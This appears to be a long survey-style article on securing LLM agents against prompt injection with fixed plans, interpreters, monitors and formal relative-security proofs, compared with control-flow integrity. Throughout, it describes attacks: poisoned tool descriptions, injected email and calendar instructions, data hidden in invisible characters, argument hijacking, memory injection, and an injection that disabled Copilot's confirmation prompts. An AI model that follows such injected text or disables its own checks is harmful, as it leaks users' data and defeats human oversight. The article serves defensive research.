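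The quarantined model could also leak any private data it receives. When it drafts a reply to a stranger's email using the user's recent messages, both are in its prompt, so instructions in the email could make it hide private information in the draft, for example in characters that don't show on screen. Dongol makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer and can base it on everything in the query. A careful planner would therefore include only the data the task needs.

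### Programs and single steps

In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes a complete program that can call both tools and quarantined models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take the pattern from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system. The three-line program for the schedule request reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss.

A program can also handle requests whose details the planner can't know in advance. If a user says "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", the planner doesn't know who or how many they are, but it can write a loop that sends one email to each person a mailbox search finds. The loop fixes the action, while the contents of the mailbox determine the recipients. If the search selects people by how often they write, a stranger who writes often enough could receive the notice. The booking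 assistant has a similar weakness. Its program gets hotels from several providers, has a quarantined model rate each one, and picks the best by the user's criteria. A hotel's description can't add a step to the program, but it might inflate that hotel's rating.

Some systems don't write the whole plan at the start. In f-secure, as Girrens and Wang describe it, the planner produces one step at a time, and the system keeps untrusted results from reaching the planner. The planner can still adapt to information the system trusts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes another system, FIDES, which hides values behind variables, as the dual LLM pattern does. Hiding the results keeps untrusted data from influencing the plan, as committing to a full plan does, but no one can inspect the later steps before the first one runs.

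*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a looser design. An isolated planner writes a reference plan, while an ordinary agent carries out the task and reads whatever it finds. The system compares each call with the reference plan, and a verifier classifies any departure as a reasonable adaptation or an attack. This allows harmless variation, but security depends on the verifier classifying departures correctly.

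### Tool descriptions as untrusted input

A planner isolated from the task's data usually still reads tool descriptions, which third parties often write. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent discover and call tools that outside developers run on their own servers.

Li and colleagues exploited this in a third attack on IsolateGPT. QuickRide's description contained an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner followed the instruction, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare, with no sign that the system had dropped a competitor.

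A malicious tool description can change how an agent uses other tools. In an example from *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks to move $5,000 between two accounts. The description of an unrelated backup tool falsely says that the account details must first be emailed to a certain address for verification. The planner adds this step to the plan. The backup tool never runs, so a defence that inspects tool outputs would find nothing wrong with it.

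Shi and colleagues tested such attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 97 tasks and 76 tools. They chose roughly 40% of the tools, ones that agents seldom use, and altered their descriptions to steer the planner towards sensitive tools such as payments. The attacks still succeeded relatively often against five existing defences, including two that enforce rules on tool use. The agents also completed most of the users' real tasks, so a victim might not notice anything. The planner was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

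Shi and colleagues' own defence, Tool-Guard, splits the tools into two groups. The planner chooses a next step from each group separately, so a tool description in one group can't influence choices in the other. All the tools start in the same group. If a proposed call doesn't fit the user's request, or its arguments come from neither the request nor earlier results, the system moves the called tool to the other group and plans again. They report that this made attacks negligible while using about 50% more tokens. However, the system must detect the first bad call, and the planner still works step by step and sees earlier results.

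Other defences leave the problem aside. The f-secure system trusts tool descriptions, and Dongol's proofs exclude both malicious tools and planning mistakes.

### Planning without seeing the tools

Li and colleagues designed ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) to keep descriptions of real tools away from the planner, which receives only the user's request and, optionally, a trusted note about the environment. A model first defines abstract tools that the task seems to need, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types, but no working code. For a request to summarise a file, it might define a DocumentLoader and a TextSummarizer. The model then writes a plan that uses these tools, as a program in a restricted form of Python. The program can have conditions and loops, but not features that would make it hard to analyse.

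ACE next looks for an installed tool to replace each abstract one. It discards installed tools whose descriptions are too different from the abstract tool's, and a model then decides whether each remaining tool can do the abstract tool's job. The model judges each pair separately, so QuickRide's description doesn't influence the decision about MetroHail. If the inputs or outputs don't match, a model also writes a translation between them.

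In an earlier version of the paper (2025), Li and colleagues write that when several installed tools fit, ACE favors plans that need fewer privileges. It ranks a plan that needs network and file access above one that also needs control of the system. If each plan needs a privilege that the other doesn't, ACE ranks neither above the other.

Before running anything, ACE analyses the program to see where private data could go. The user states how sensitive the request is, and each tool has a clearance. If a program loads bank details, labelled "financial", and passes them to an email tool cleared only for "personal" data, ACE rejects it. ACE also follows data through loops. For example, a loop might send a variable over the network and then load bank details into that variable. The first pass sends an empty string, but the second would send the bank details. ACE catches this by recalculating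 the labels for each further pass until they stop changing. Li and colleagues offer no formal proof that the check catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex for their analysis to cover.

During execution, each tool runs in its own container with only the data and privileges it needs. Trusted software passes values between the tools and checks that each value has the expected type. When the researchers repeated one of the QuickRide attacks on ACE, the malicious text failed this check because the plan called for a fare. The user received MetroHail's real price and an error for QuickRide. A type check helps less when a tool is supposed to return text, because an attacker's text also has the right type.

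The main security test used INJECAGENT, a benchmark of 1,054 cases. In each one, a tool's output contains instructions meant to make the agent call one of 52 attacker tools. No attacker tool ran, whichever model did the planning. This follows from ACE's design, which never lets a model choose calls after reading a tool's output. For comparison, attacks succeeded 7% of the time against a model that other researchers had trained to tell instructions from data.

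The share of cases in which ACE also used the right tool for the user's request depended heavily on the model:

| Planning models | Matched the right tool | Ran without error once matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |

These utility figures are generous because the benchmark uses simulated tools and doesn't check whether the answer was correct. The security score is also generous, since a run that fails before calling any tool counts as secure.

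On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacker tools ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues do not count these as violations because the injected text played no part. In one case, the user asked about investing in a new sector, and ACE chose the attacker's market analysis tool because its description fitted the task. Excluding these cases is fair in a test for prompt injection, but they show that a malicious tool can still enter a plan if its description fits the task. The tool will then receive whatever data the plan sends it.

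ACE also did well on a benchmark from the software company LangChain that does check the final result. With GPT-4.1, it completed 95.0% of tasks that required typing a word with a single tool, 80.0% when each letter had its own tool, and 85.7% of questions about a small database. The researchers used the benchmark's task descriptions to write the trusted note for the planner, so the note indicated roughly what kind of tools would be available. Matching gets more expensive as the number of tools grows, because a model may have to judge every pair. The average cost per request rose from $0.01 with one tool to $0.27 with 26.

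### The cost of abstract planning

Girrens and Wang added the same idea to SPA as an option and tested it on AgentDojo. With data-flow checks off, abstract planning cut SPA's task completion rate from 53.0% to 14.1%. About 75% of the abstract runs failed because SPA could not match an invented tool to an installed one. Only 9–12% reached execution, and SPA completed none of the travel tasks.

Differences in set-up probably explain some of the gap between these results and ACE's. SPA used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and considered at most three candidates for each abstract tool. The tasks also differ, since each INJECAGENT case needs only one correct match, whereas SPA abandons a request if any tool in the plan lacks one. If each match independently had an 80% chance of success, all the tools in a four-tool plan would be matched only 41% of the time.

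The comparison also doesn't measure the benefit of abstract planning, because the attacks in these tests came through tool outputs, not tool descriptions. A company that writes or vets all its agent's tools can show the planner the real list and avoid the loss. If the tools come from strangers, ACE's trusted note may recover some of the loss, since someone who knows which tools are installed can outline what they do in general terms without copying their descriptions.

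## Enforcing the plan during execution

A committed plan protects an agent only if ordinary software holds execution to it. The parts of this arrangement correspond roughly to those of control-flow integrity (CFI) in a program:

| In a program | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Control-flow graph: the map of permitted moves | Plan: the permitted steps for one request |
| Indirect jump: the program looks up the destination as it runs | A tool call that a model chooses after reading earlier results |
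| Return-oriented programming (ROP): an attacker chains code the program already contains | An attacker gets the agent to recombine tools it may already use |
| Check before each indirect jump | Interpreter that runs only the planned steps |
| Data-only attack: values change but the path is permitted | A planned call runs with an argument that the attacker supplied |

An attacker can get a coding agent to do harm using only legitimate developer tools, a technique that *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) compares to return-oriented programming (ROP). The tools never call one another and share only a workspace, so a scanner that examines each one before release finds nothing wrong.

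A fixed plan is in one respect stricter than control-flow integrity (CFI). CFI keeps a program's indirect jumps but limits their targets, whereas under a fixed plan no model chooses the next call, and the only choices left are between branches the planner wrote.

The comparison breaks down because a compiler derives a control-flow graph from code, which determines the correct moves, whereas a model writes a plan from a sentence. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* compares the whole agent to a compiler, since both turn a high-level description into operations a computer can run. Compiler correctness has an exact definition, which is that the compiled program must behave as the source code prescribes. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that it meets this definition. The paper argues that agents have no adequate counterpart to this definition, and proposes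 its four integrity properties as one. Even with those properties, nobody can prove that a plan correctly interprets "send today's schedule to my boss", because the request doesn't specify whether to include a medical appointment.

It also matters when the graph is drawn. An analysis tool draws a program's graph before any attacker sends input, but a model could draw an agent's graph after reading hostile text. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) points out that such a graph reproduces the attacker's version of the task, and that nothing in the graph reveals that it differs from the user's. The paper's defence has a model build a second graph without access to untrusted content, then compares the agent's behaviour with that graph.

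### SPA's plan language

SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, shows in detail how enforcement can work. Its planner must return a list of steps in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. There are six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `tool` | Calls a tool and stores the result |
| `q-llm` | Gives data to the quarantined model and stores its answer |
| `retrieve` | Loads a result saved from an earlier request |
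| `display` | Shows text or stored values to the user |
| `condition` | Tests a value and runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

Only a `tool` step can affect anything outside the system. The language leaves out most features of ordinary programming languages. An argument can be a fixed value, a stored result, part of a stored result, or a list or record made up of these. The planner can't do arithmetic, fill in text templates or define functions. A condition can compare two values or check that a value exists, but it can't join tests with "and" or "or", so the planner must nest conditions instead.

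These limits let a checker work out from the text of the plan exactly which values each step depends on. ACE's Python plans are more flexible but harder to analyse. Girrens and Wang also wanted a small, uniform set of steps because a model can write those more reliably.

Suppose an agent has tools called `read_calendar` and `send_email`, and the deployer's note to the planner includes the boss's address. The request to email today's schedule could then become this plan:

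```json
{
  "steps": [
    {
      "type": "tool",
      "tool_name": "read_calendar",
      "inputs": {"day": "today"},
      "output": "entries",
      "intent": "Get today's calendar entries",
      "output_semantics": "The user's calendar entries for today"
    },
    {
      "type": "q-llm",
      "inputs": {"entries": {"var": "entries"}},
      "prompt": "Write these calendar entries as a short schedule.",
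      "output_schema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"text": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["text"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      },
      "output": "schedule",
      "intent": "Turn the entries into readable text",
      "output_semantics": "Today's schedule as text"
    },
    {
      "type": "tool",
      "tool_name": "send_email",
      "inputs": {
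        "to": "john.doe@company.com",
        "subject": "Today's schedule",
        "body": {"attr": {"var": "schedule", "path": ["text"]}}
      },
      "output": "receipt",
      "intent": "Send the schedule to the user's boss",
      "output_semantics": "Confirmation that the email was sent"
    },
    {
      "type": "display",
      "items": ["Today's schedule has gone to john.doe@company.com."]
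    }
  ]
}
```

If a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the interpreter stores the text in the variable `entries` and passes it to the quarantined model, which must return a record with a single text field. The interpreter then puts the text from that field in the body of the email and moves on to the next step.

### From planner to interpreter

SPA calls the planner once per request. The prompt contains the rules of the language, three worked examples, the list of tools and the user's request. It also describes any saved results but leaves out their contents. If the planner's output isn't a valid plan, SPA ends the request without trying to repair the output.

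A checker then goes through the plan before any tool runs. It confirms that every variable has a value before a step uses it, that no step overwrites an earlier variable, and that variables created inside a branch or loop are used only there. Another check tracks trust and secrecy labels through the plan. Depending on the deployer's rules, it could reject the plan above because the email body comes from a calendar that other people can edit.

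The interpreter runs an accepted plan's steps in order. At each step it looks up the inputs, carries out the operation and stores the result. At a condition it runs one of the two lists of steps, and at a loop it repeats the enclosed list for each item. It has no operation for adding, removing or reordering steps, so no text can make it do so. The deployer can also run a tool in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit.

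The interpreter stops the whole request if a tool fails, if a value has the wrong format, or if a step refers to a field that doesn't exist. It never sends the plan back to the planner for correction, partly to keep hostile text away from the planner. Girrens and Wang also didn't want a planner to receive the checker's objections, because it could then keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the plan passed the check.

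Stopping a plan does not undo the steps that have already run. If a plan cancels one hotel booking and then makes another, a failure after the cancellation leaves the user without a room. An attacker who controls the second hotel's tool could cause that failure. Girrens and Wang's security goals cover leaks and unauthorised influence but not this kind of disruption.

### CaMeL

Many later designs build on CaMeL, the system behind the code-then-execute pattern. Its interpreter runs a program that the planner wrote in advance, and passes untrusted content to a quarantined model when the program requires it. This fixes the control flow, but Foerster and colleagues note that it doesn't by itself protect the arguments of the calls or the values that decide the conditions.

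CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the tool's policy. As Girrens and Wang note, such policies can express rules that SPA's simpler labels can't, but the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* rates CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction integrity and data flow integrity. It gives CaMeL no credit for the other two properties, because CaMeL trusts its tools and doesn't stop untrusted text from biasing a model's judgement. For example, a paper under review could include text praising its own quality, which could lead the model to score it higher without causing any unauthorised calls.

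### Counting the permitted sequences

Counting the possible sequences of tool calls shows how much a plan restricts an agent. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and a task takes two calls. If the model can choose any tool each time, there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible sequences. An allow-list containing only the calendar and email tools leaves 2 × 2 = 4, and a fixed list of calls leaves 1.

The differences grow with the length of the task. With five calls, the unrestricted agent can follow 3.2 million sequences and the agent with an allow-list can follow 32, but the agent with a fixed list can still follow only one. An allow-list also permits sequences that the user wouldn't want. If the agent can make three calls, it can read the calendar and then send two emails, one of them to an attacker.

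Conditions make a plan less restrictive because they allow a run to take different paths. A plan with 40 two-way conditions has at least 41 possible paths, and up to 2^40, or about a trillion, if the conditions come one after another. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. Their own plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Every path still consists of calls that the planner wrote, so no path can include an email that isn't in the plan.

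The count also leaves out the arguments. The schedule task permits only one sequence, but the body of the email in that sequence can contain any text. Like the precision scores for CFI, the count measures how many options remain, not how much harm they could do.

### Security relative to a reference agent

With a framework called PlanTERS, Dongol set out to prove what an attacker can learn from an agent. The traditional standard, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for many useful agents. If a user wants an assistant to answer every meeting request with the user's calendar, an attacker can get the calendar by asking for a meeting.

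PlanTERS compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run the same plan and send every tool call through the same monitor, software that allows or refuses calls. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same input but the user's secrets differ, and the attacker can tell the secrets apart because it observes different results. For every leak in the real agent, the reference agent must also have a leak involving the same two secrets, though the attacker may have to send it a different message.

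Suppose an email tells the meeting assistant to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. This does not violate relative security, because the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in response to an ordinary meeting request. If the email also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, that does violate relative security, because no email makes the reference agent send the code.

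Dongol explains a weakness in the definition with a guessing game. The reference agent reads a guess from the attacker and reveals only whether it matches a secret, but an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still satisfies the definition, because the attacker could have told any two secrets apart by guessing one of them. A stricter version rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before the secrets are known.

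Relative security doesn't limit how much the plan itself discloses, but a developer can analyse that separately, as though injections didn't exist. For example, if the reference agent reveals at most the calendar and the real agent is relatively secure, the real agent also reveals at most the calendar.

### The fence theorem

In PlanTERS a trusted interpreter runs the plan, but the model that reads untrusted text can still request extra calls. A fence is a rule by which the monitor revokes certain tools once the agent reads something untrusted. Dongol proved that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, whatever text the model treats as an instruction, under these conditions:

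- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, at the first untrusted read.
- No trusted input gives any of those tools back.
- Each injection that the model obeys produces a single tool call, and the agent doesn't store the result.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's answers. The arguments of the injected call may depend on the secrets.
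- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing or any refusals. The theorem compares only runs in which equally many calls reach the attacker between one read and the next.
- The run ends. For runs that may go on forever, the model must not be able to keep obeying injections forever.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor blocks it, the attacker sees nothing, and the reference agent waits. Both agents then take the same next step of the plan, with their monitors in the same state. The proof also establishes the stricter version of relative security that rules out the guessing game. If the attacker can time the agent's steps, the proof also requires that the secrets not affect which steps the plan takes.

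The idea of relative security comes from research on processors that run instructions early, before knowing whether they will be needed. On those processors, a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough. In an agent, an injection brings its own leaking call, which the model may make at any time after reading the injection. Dongol's three plans give up sending email at different points. Only Early Fence is secure, because it does so before reading the untrusted email. Late Fence and Middle Fence leave a gap in which the model can make the call.

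An agent that handles successive requests eventually needs its tools back. In a case called Stale Loop, the user's next report restores the sending tool while the attacker's earlier email is still in the model's context, and the model sends the new report to the attacker. Dongol proved that a fence still works if the monitor restores the tools only when a new session clears that context, again provided that the model can't keep obeying forever.

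The theorem also rests on seven assumptions about the deployed system:

1. A trusted interpreter runs the plan.
2. Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
3. Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
4. Refused calls have no effect that the attacker can see.
5. The attacker can't observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
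6. A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted text.
7. Outsiders can't write to the sources that the system treats as trusted.

Some of these assumptions can easily fail in real products. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. Long-term memory can carry an injected instruction into a new session, as happened in a published attack on ChatGPT in 2024. Dongol modelled that attack and found that a fence stops it if the system treats the memory as untrusted text on every load.

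### Why a monitor that refuses everything passes

A fence can also block the user's own task. In the schedule example, the calendar is untrusted and email is a tool that an injection might call. The monitor would revoke the email tool as soon as the agent read the calendar, so the agent couldn't send the planned email.

Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send the email either. A monitor that refuses every call therefore satisfies relative security for any plan, since the real agent never sends the attacker anything and so has no leak for the reference agent to match. Dongol says developers must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

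Removing a tool can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a plan includes emailing a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent put the same secret into a web request. The agent passes because the reference agent leaks the secret too. If the monitor then revokes only the email tool, the agent fails, because it still leaks the secret through the web request while the reference agent no longer leaks it.

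SPA doesn't need this kind of restriction because none of its models can request a tool while the plan is running. PlanTERS treats two-model designs like SPA separately because an injection in them can corrupt only the quarantined model's answers.

### The 25 verdicts

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents, each with a particular plan and monitor. Ten are relatively secure and nine leak. Whether the other six are relatively secure depends on what the attacker can see or on further assumptions about the model. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Claude helped generate the proofs, and Isabelle checked every one.

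Most of the plain "secure" verdicts cover only the attack written into each example. Allow-List, for instance, lets the agent fetch one newsletter's web address and nothing else. It is secure against two particular injections, but a third could make the agent fetch the newsletter only when a secret has a certain value. An attacker who sees whether the request went out would learn whether the secret has that value.

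In several other cases, the outcome depends on the order of events. For example, one monitor allows a single email per run. If the agent sends its planned email before reading anything untrusted, that uses up the allowance, and no injected email can follow. If the agent reads the attacker's email first, an injection can use the allowance to send the reset code, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply.

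Another case shows why the theorem covers only injections that make a single call. If an injection can run a small program that changes the plan's variables, it can copy a secret into a variable that the plan is about to send. The fence doesn't stop the leak because the call that sends the secret is part of the plan. Dongol proved that a fence is enough against such programs if the system discards their changes and the monitor blocks their reads as well as their calls.

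PlanTERS leaves out several kinds of risk:

- injections that make the agent act without leaking anything;
- systems of several agents;
- side channels, and guarantees about probabilities;
- tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as a search engine run by the attacker;
- mistakes by the planner.

It also can't assess an agent whose model chooses every call, because such an agent has no fixed plan for a reference agent to run.

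### Integrity relative to the same reference

An injected payment may cost the user money without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to an agent's actions. For each run, the definition records the trusted inputs and the agent's effects, such as payments and messages, in the order they occur. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different records, something other than those inputs changed the agent's behaviour. Relative integrity requires that the reference agent could produce each of the two records, given the same trusted inputs and some message from the attacker.

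Suppose Bob has emailed an invoice and the user tells the agent to pay it. The reference agent pays once, taking the payee and the amount from the invoice. Dongol considers four invoices, with a model that obeys all of them:

| Invoice | Relative integrity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | Holds |
| Tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory | Holds |
| Tells the agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Fails |
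| Tells the agent to delete Bob's email afterwards | Fails |

The change of payee satisfies relative integrity because the attacker could have written Mallory's name in the payee field, and the reference agent would have paid her. The user still loses the money, but the fault is in the plan, which takes the payee from the invoice, and relative integrity doesn't cover faults that the reference agent shares. An agent that pays both Mallory and Bob whatever the invoice contains also satisfies relative integrity, because the attacker didn't cause that bug.

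The order of events in the record matters. If an attacker delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it, the record contains the same inputs and effects as a normal run, but in a different order. A reference agent that respects cancellations could never produce that record, so relative integrity fails.

Dongol proved that a fence gives relative integrity for every plan under similar conditions to the earlier theorem, including the one that no trusted input gives the revoked tools back. Other defences often stop leaks but not unwanted actions, or the reverse:

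| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds |
| Plan gives up sending before reading the email | Holds | Holds |
| Plan gives up sending after reading the email | Fails | Fails |
| One email allowed, and the plan sends it first | Holds | Holds |
| One email allowed, and the injection sends it first | Fails | Fails |
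| Allow-list for the web address | Holds | Fails |
| Marking untrusted text so that the model ignores it | Fails | Fails |
| Quarantined model without labels on its answers | Fails | Holds |
| Quarantined model with labels on its answers | Holds | Holds |

Each result covers one small agent and usually one attack. The allow-list fails on integrity because an injection can still make the agent fetch the newsletter, which the user never asked for. Marking untrusted text fails because PlanTERS assumes worst-case behavior from the model, so the result doesn't show how often a real model would ignore the marking. The labelled quarantined model passes, but the monitor also blocks the honest reply.

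Restricting an agent's tools can block the user's task along with the attack. In one task from AgentDojo's banking suite, a bill contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. Following it leaks nothing, but the agent pays twice where the reference agent pays at most once, which violates relative integrity. Revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill prevents the extra payment, but also stops the agent from paying the bill. Allowing payments only to the user's known billers lets the real payment through and blocks the attacker's, although an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller a second time.

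Enforcement also fails if the agent can change the rules. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked the user before running commands, but it didn't ask before editing the settings file that controlled those prompts. A vulnerability reported in 2025 let an injection make the agent turn off the prompts and then run a command. Dongol proved that keeping the settings out of the agent's reach restores relative integrity in a model of the attack, and Microsoft's later changes to its editor took a similar approach.

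Some attacks pass both tests because one reference run accounts for the leak and a different one accounts for the action. In one example, a support desk's plan reads a customer's credential and order details, then an email. It asks a quarantined model whether the email contains the credential, and sends the order details if the answer is yes. An attacker who doesn't know the credential sends an email claiming to have already passed the check. The model accepts the claim, and the same email works for every customer.

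The support desk satisfies relative security because the reference agent already confirms whether a guessed credential is right, and relative integrity because an honest customer would receive the same reply. However, no single email could get two customers' orders from the reference agent. Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to account for both the leak and the actions, and the support desk does not meet this requirement.

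Recorded games of Tensor Trust, in which players write prompts to guard an access code, contain a similar weakness. A single 18-character input got past the defences of 43 players, though Dongol selected these defences as examples, not as a representative sample. The support desk can avoid this weakness by having the model only extract the credential from the email and having ordinary code compare it with the real one. Relative robustness then holds whatever the model extracts, because no email can match two different credentials.

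## Attacks that stay on the permitted path

Control-flow integrity (CFI) doesn't stop data-only attacks, which change a program's data but keep to its permitted paths. A committed plan leaves an agent open to the same kind of attack. The attack is often easier to carry out against an agent, because an attacker needs a memory error to change a program's data, while an agent takes in data from strangers as part of its normal work.

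### Attacks on a program's data

In the early 2000s, most attackers who exploited a memory error overwrote a return address or a function pointer. Researchers knew that an attacker could overwrite other data, but generally thought such attacks were rare against real software. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, suspected that attackers had no reason to use them while the easier method still worked.

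To find out, they took memory errors already reported in server programs and tried to exploit them without touching any address that the program jumps to. They chose servers because 73 of the 87 memory errors in five years of advisories from CERT, an organisation that tracks software vulnerabilities, were in programs that serve remote users. They attacked four kinds of data:

| Kind of data | Program attacked | What the program used the data for |
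|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A web server and a Telnet server | Finding the programs it may run |
| User identity | An FTP server | Returning to an ordinary user's rights after briefly using an administrator's |
| User input | Another web server | Handling a request that had already passed a safety check |
| Decision-making | An SSH server | Recording whether the user had logged in |

In every case the attack gave them as much control as a conventional attack on the same error would have done.

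The SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, is the simplest example. It sets a variable to 0 and changes it to 1 when the user gives a correct password. The researchers used a memory error to change the variable themselves. The server rejected their password and then opened a session anyway. (For this test they made the server skip a checksum that their program didn't calculate, but a published attack on the same error did calculate it.)

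CFI cannot detect this attack, however precise its graph. In normal use the server sometimes opens a session and sometimes asks for the password again, so the graph has to include both paths. The code fixes the two destinations of the branch between them, so CFI doesn't check that branch. A shadow stack doesn't help either, because every function returns to its proper caller. Chen and colleagues concluded that CFI may not be an accurate enough approximation of security.

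They also found these attacks harder to construct than conventional ones. An attacker who controls a return address can use much the same code against any program, but one who changes data has to understand what a particular program does with it. The team failed to attack the mail server Sendmail, which they knew less well than the others. They could not use most of the data they considered, because the memory error has to occur after the program stores a value and before it last uses it. They therefore advised programmers to keep sensitive values in memory as briefly as possible. The SSH attack would have failed if the server had reset its variable to 0 after reading each message.

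### Data-oriented programming

Each attack from 2005 changed very little data to do one specific thing. Carlini and colleagues later showed that an attacker who controls the arguments of C's `printf` function can do far more, but C library developers can restrict that function, and some have. Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016) that attackers don't need such a function.

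Like return-oriented programming (ROP), data-oriented programming combines small fragments of the program's own code. But its fragments run on a path the program could normally take, and the attacker changes only the values they work on. A loop in the program runs the fragments repeatedly, so the attacker can perform a different operation in each iteration.

Hu and colleagues searched nine real programs and found 7,518 suitable fragments and 5,052 suitable loops. They confirmed that known memory errors gave access to 1,273 of the fragments. Eight of the nine programs had the fragments needed to simulate arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed in two of them that an attacker could combine the pieces to do so. They confirmed only two partly because there are far too many possible combinations to search, so they had to build their attacks partly by hand.

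The researchers completed three attacks on the file server ProFTPD, all with non-executable memory and randomised addresses enabled. One obtained the server's private encryption key. Another took more than 700 exchanges to prepare and turned the server into a bot that carried out commands sent over the network. The third made read-only memory writable. CFI's guarantee assumes that a program cannot modify its own code, so an attacker who removed that protection by changing only data could then hijack the control flow. The researchers confirmed that this worked against bin-CFI, one of the coarse schemes from 2013, and against schemes like the original one from 2005.

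### Data-flow integrity

A defence against data-only attacks has to check the data as well as the jumps. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) proposed one that works much like CFI. Before the program runs, an analysis determines, for each instruction that reads a value, which instructions could properly have written it. While the program runs, a table records which instruction last wrote to each location in memory. Before each read, the program looks up the last writer and stops if it isn't in the permitted set.

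In a simplified version of the SSH login, line 1 sets the login variable to 0, and line 8 sets it to 1 after a correct password. When the program reads the variable, its value must have been last written by one of those two lines. If an oversized message overwrites the variable, the last writer is instead the code that received the message, so the program stops before it acts on the corrupted value.

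Castro and colleagues tested the defence against two of the attacks from Chen and colleagues, one on the SSH login and one on a web server's configuration, and it stopped both. It also stopped 18 artificial attacks and two real ones that targeted return addresses and other control data. It never stops a correct program, because the analysis includes every instruction that might properly have written a value. Like CFI, it therefore misses some attacks. For example, the analysis treats all the fields of a record as one, so the defence misses an overflow from one field into the next.

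Checking data slows programs much more than checking jumps does, because programs read and write memory constantly. The full version made processor-heavy programs take 103% longer on average. A lighter version, which checks control data and some local variables, still caught the SSH attack and made them take 44% longer. The original CFI scheme had added 16%. Memory use rose by about half. A web server slowed down less, since it spends much of its time waiting for the network. Its responses took 0.1% longer under light load, but its maximum request rate fell by 23%.

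To achieve these figures, Castro and colleagues gave the same identifier to all instructions whose values the program uses in exactly the same places, which made the permitted sets much smaller. Without this optimisation, some programs ran more than ten times slower. Sharing identifiers loses no precision here, because the merged instructions belong to the same permitted sets. In CFI, it can merge targets that should stay separate.

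Preventing all memory errors would also stop data-only attacks, but Hu and colleagues cite an average slowdown of 116% for one system that does this. Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* that defenders had not adequately addressed these threats, and Chong (2025) reached the same conclusion six years later in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*.

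### Harmful arguments in planned calls

Data-flow integrity checks which instruction wrote a value but not whether the value is right. If an attacker puts their own account number on an invoice, an agent's payment tool still receives the number from the source the planner specified, so a check on its route would pass.

*PlanGuard* distinguishes injections that make an agent call a tool unrelated to the request from those that make it call the right tool with manipulated arguments, which the paper calls argument hijacking. In its example, a user asks an agent to delete a temporary folder, and an injection makes it delete a system folder instead. A committed plan would prevent this if the planner copied the folder's name from the request.

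The invoice is a harder case because the planner doesn't know the account number in advance. A detector for injected instructions may also miss the attack, because the invoice need not contain any. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend treating everything a tool returns as untrusted and validating it before another tool uses it. Validation can catch a number with too many digits, but the attacker's account is presumably real, with a valid number.

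A harmful argument can also leak information. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file makes the agent add settings from a private file, which may contain passwords, to the body of the email. Only the body is harmful, since the user asked for the email and the recipient's address is correct.

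Agents that remember earlier requests keep these values available for longer. Chen and colleagues found that a memory error often came too early or too late to affect the data they wanted to change. But an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday keeps the attacker's number available until it pays. Girrens and Wang call this a delayed execution attack. They distinguish it from a delayed planning attack, in which stored text reaches the planner and changes a later plan. Hiding stored contents from the planner stops delayed planning attacks but not delayed execution attacks.

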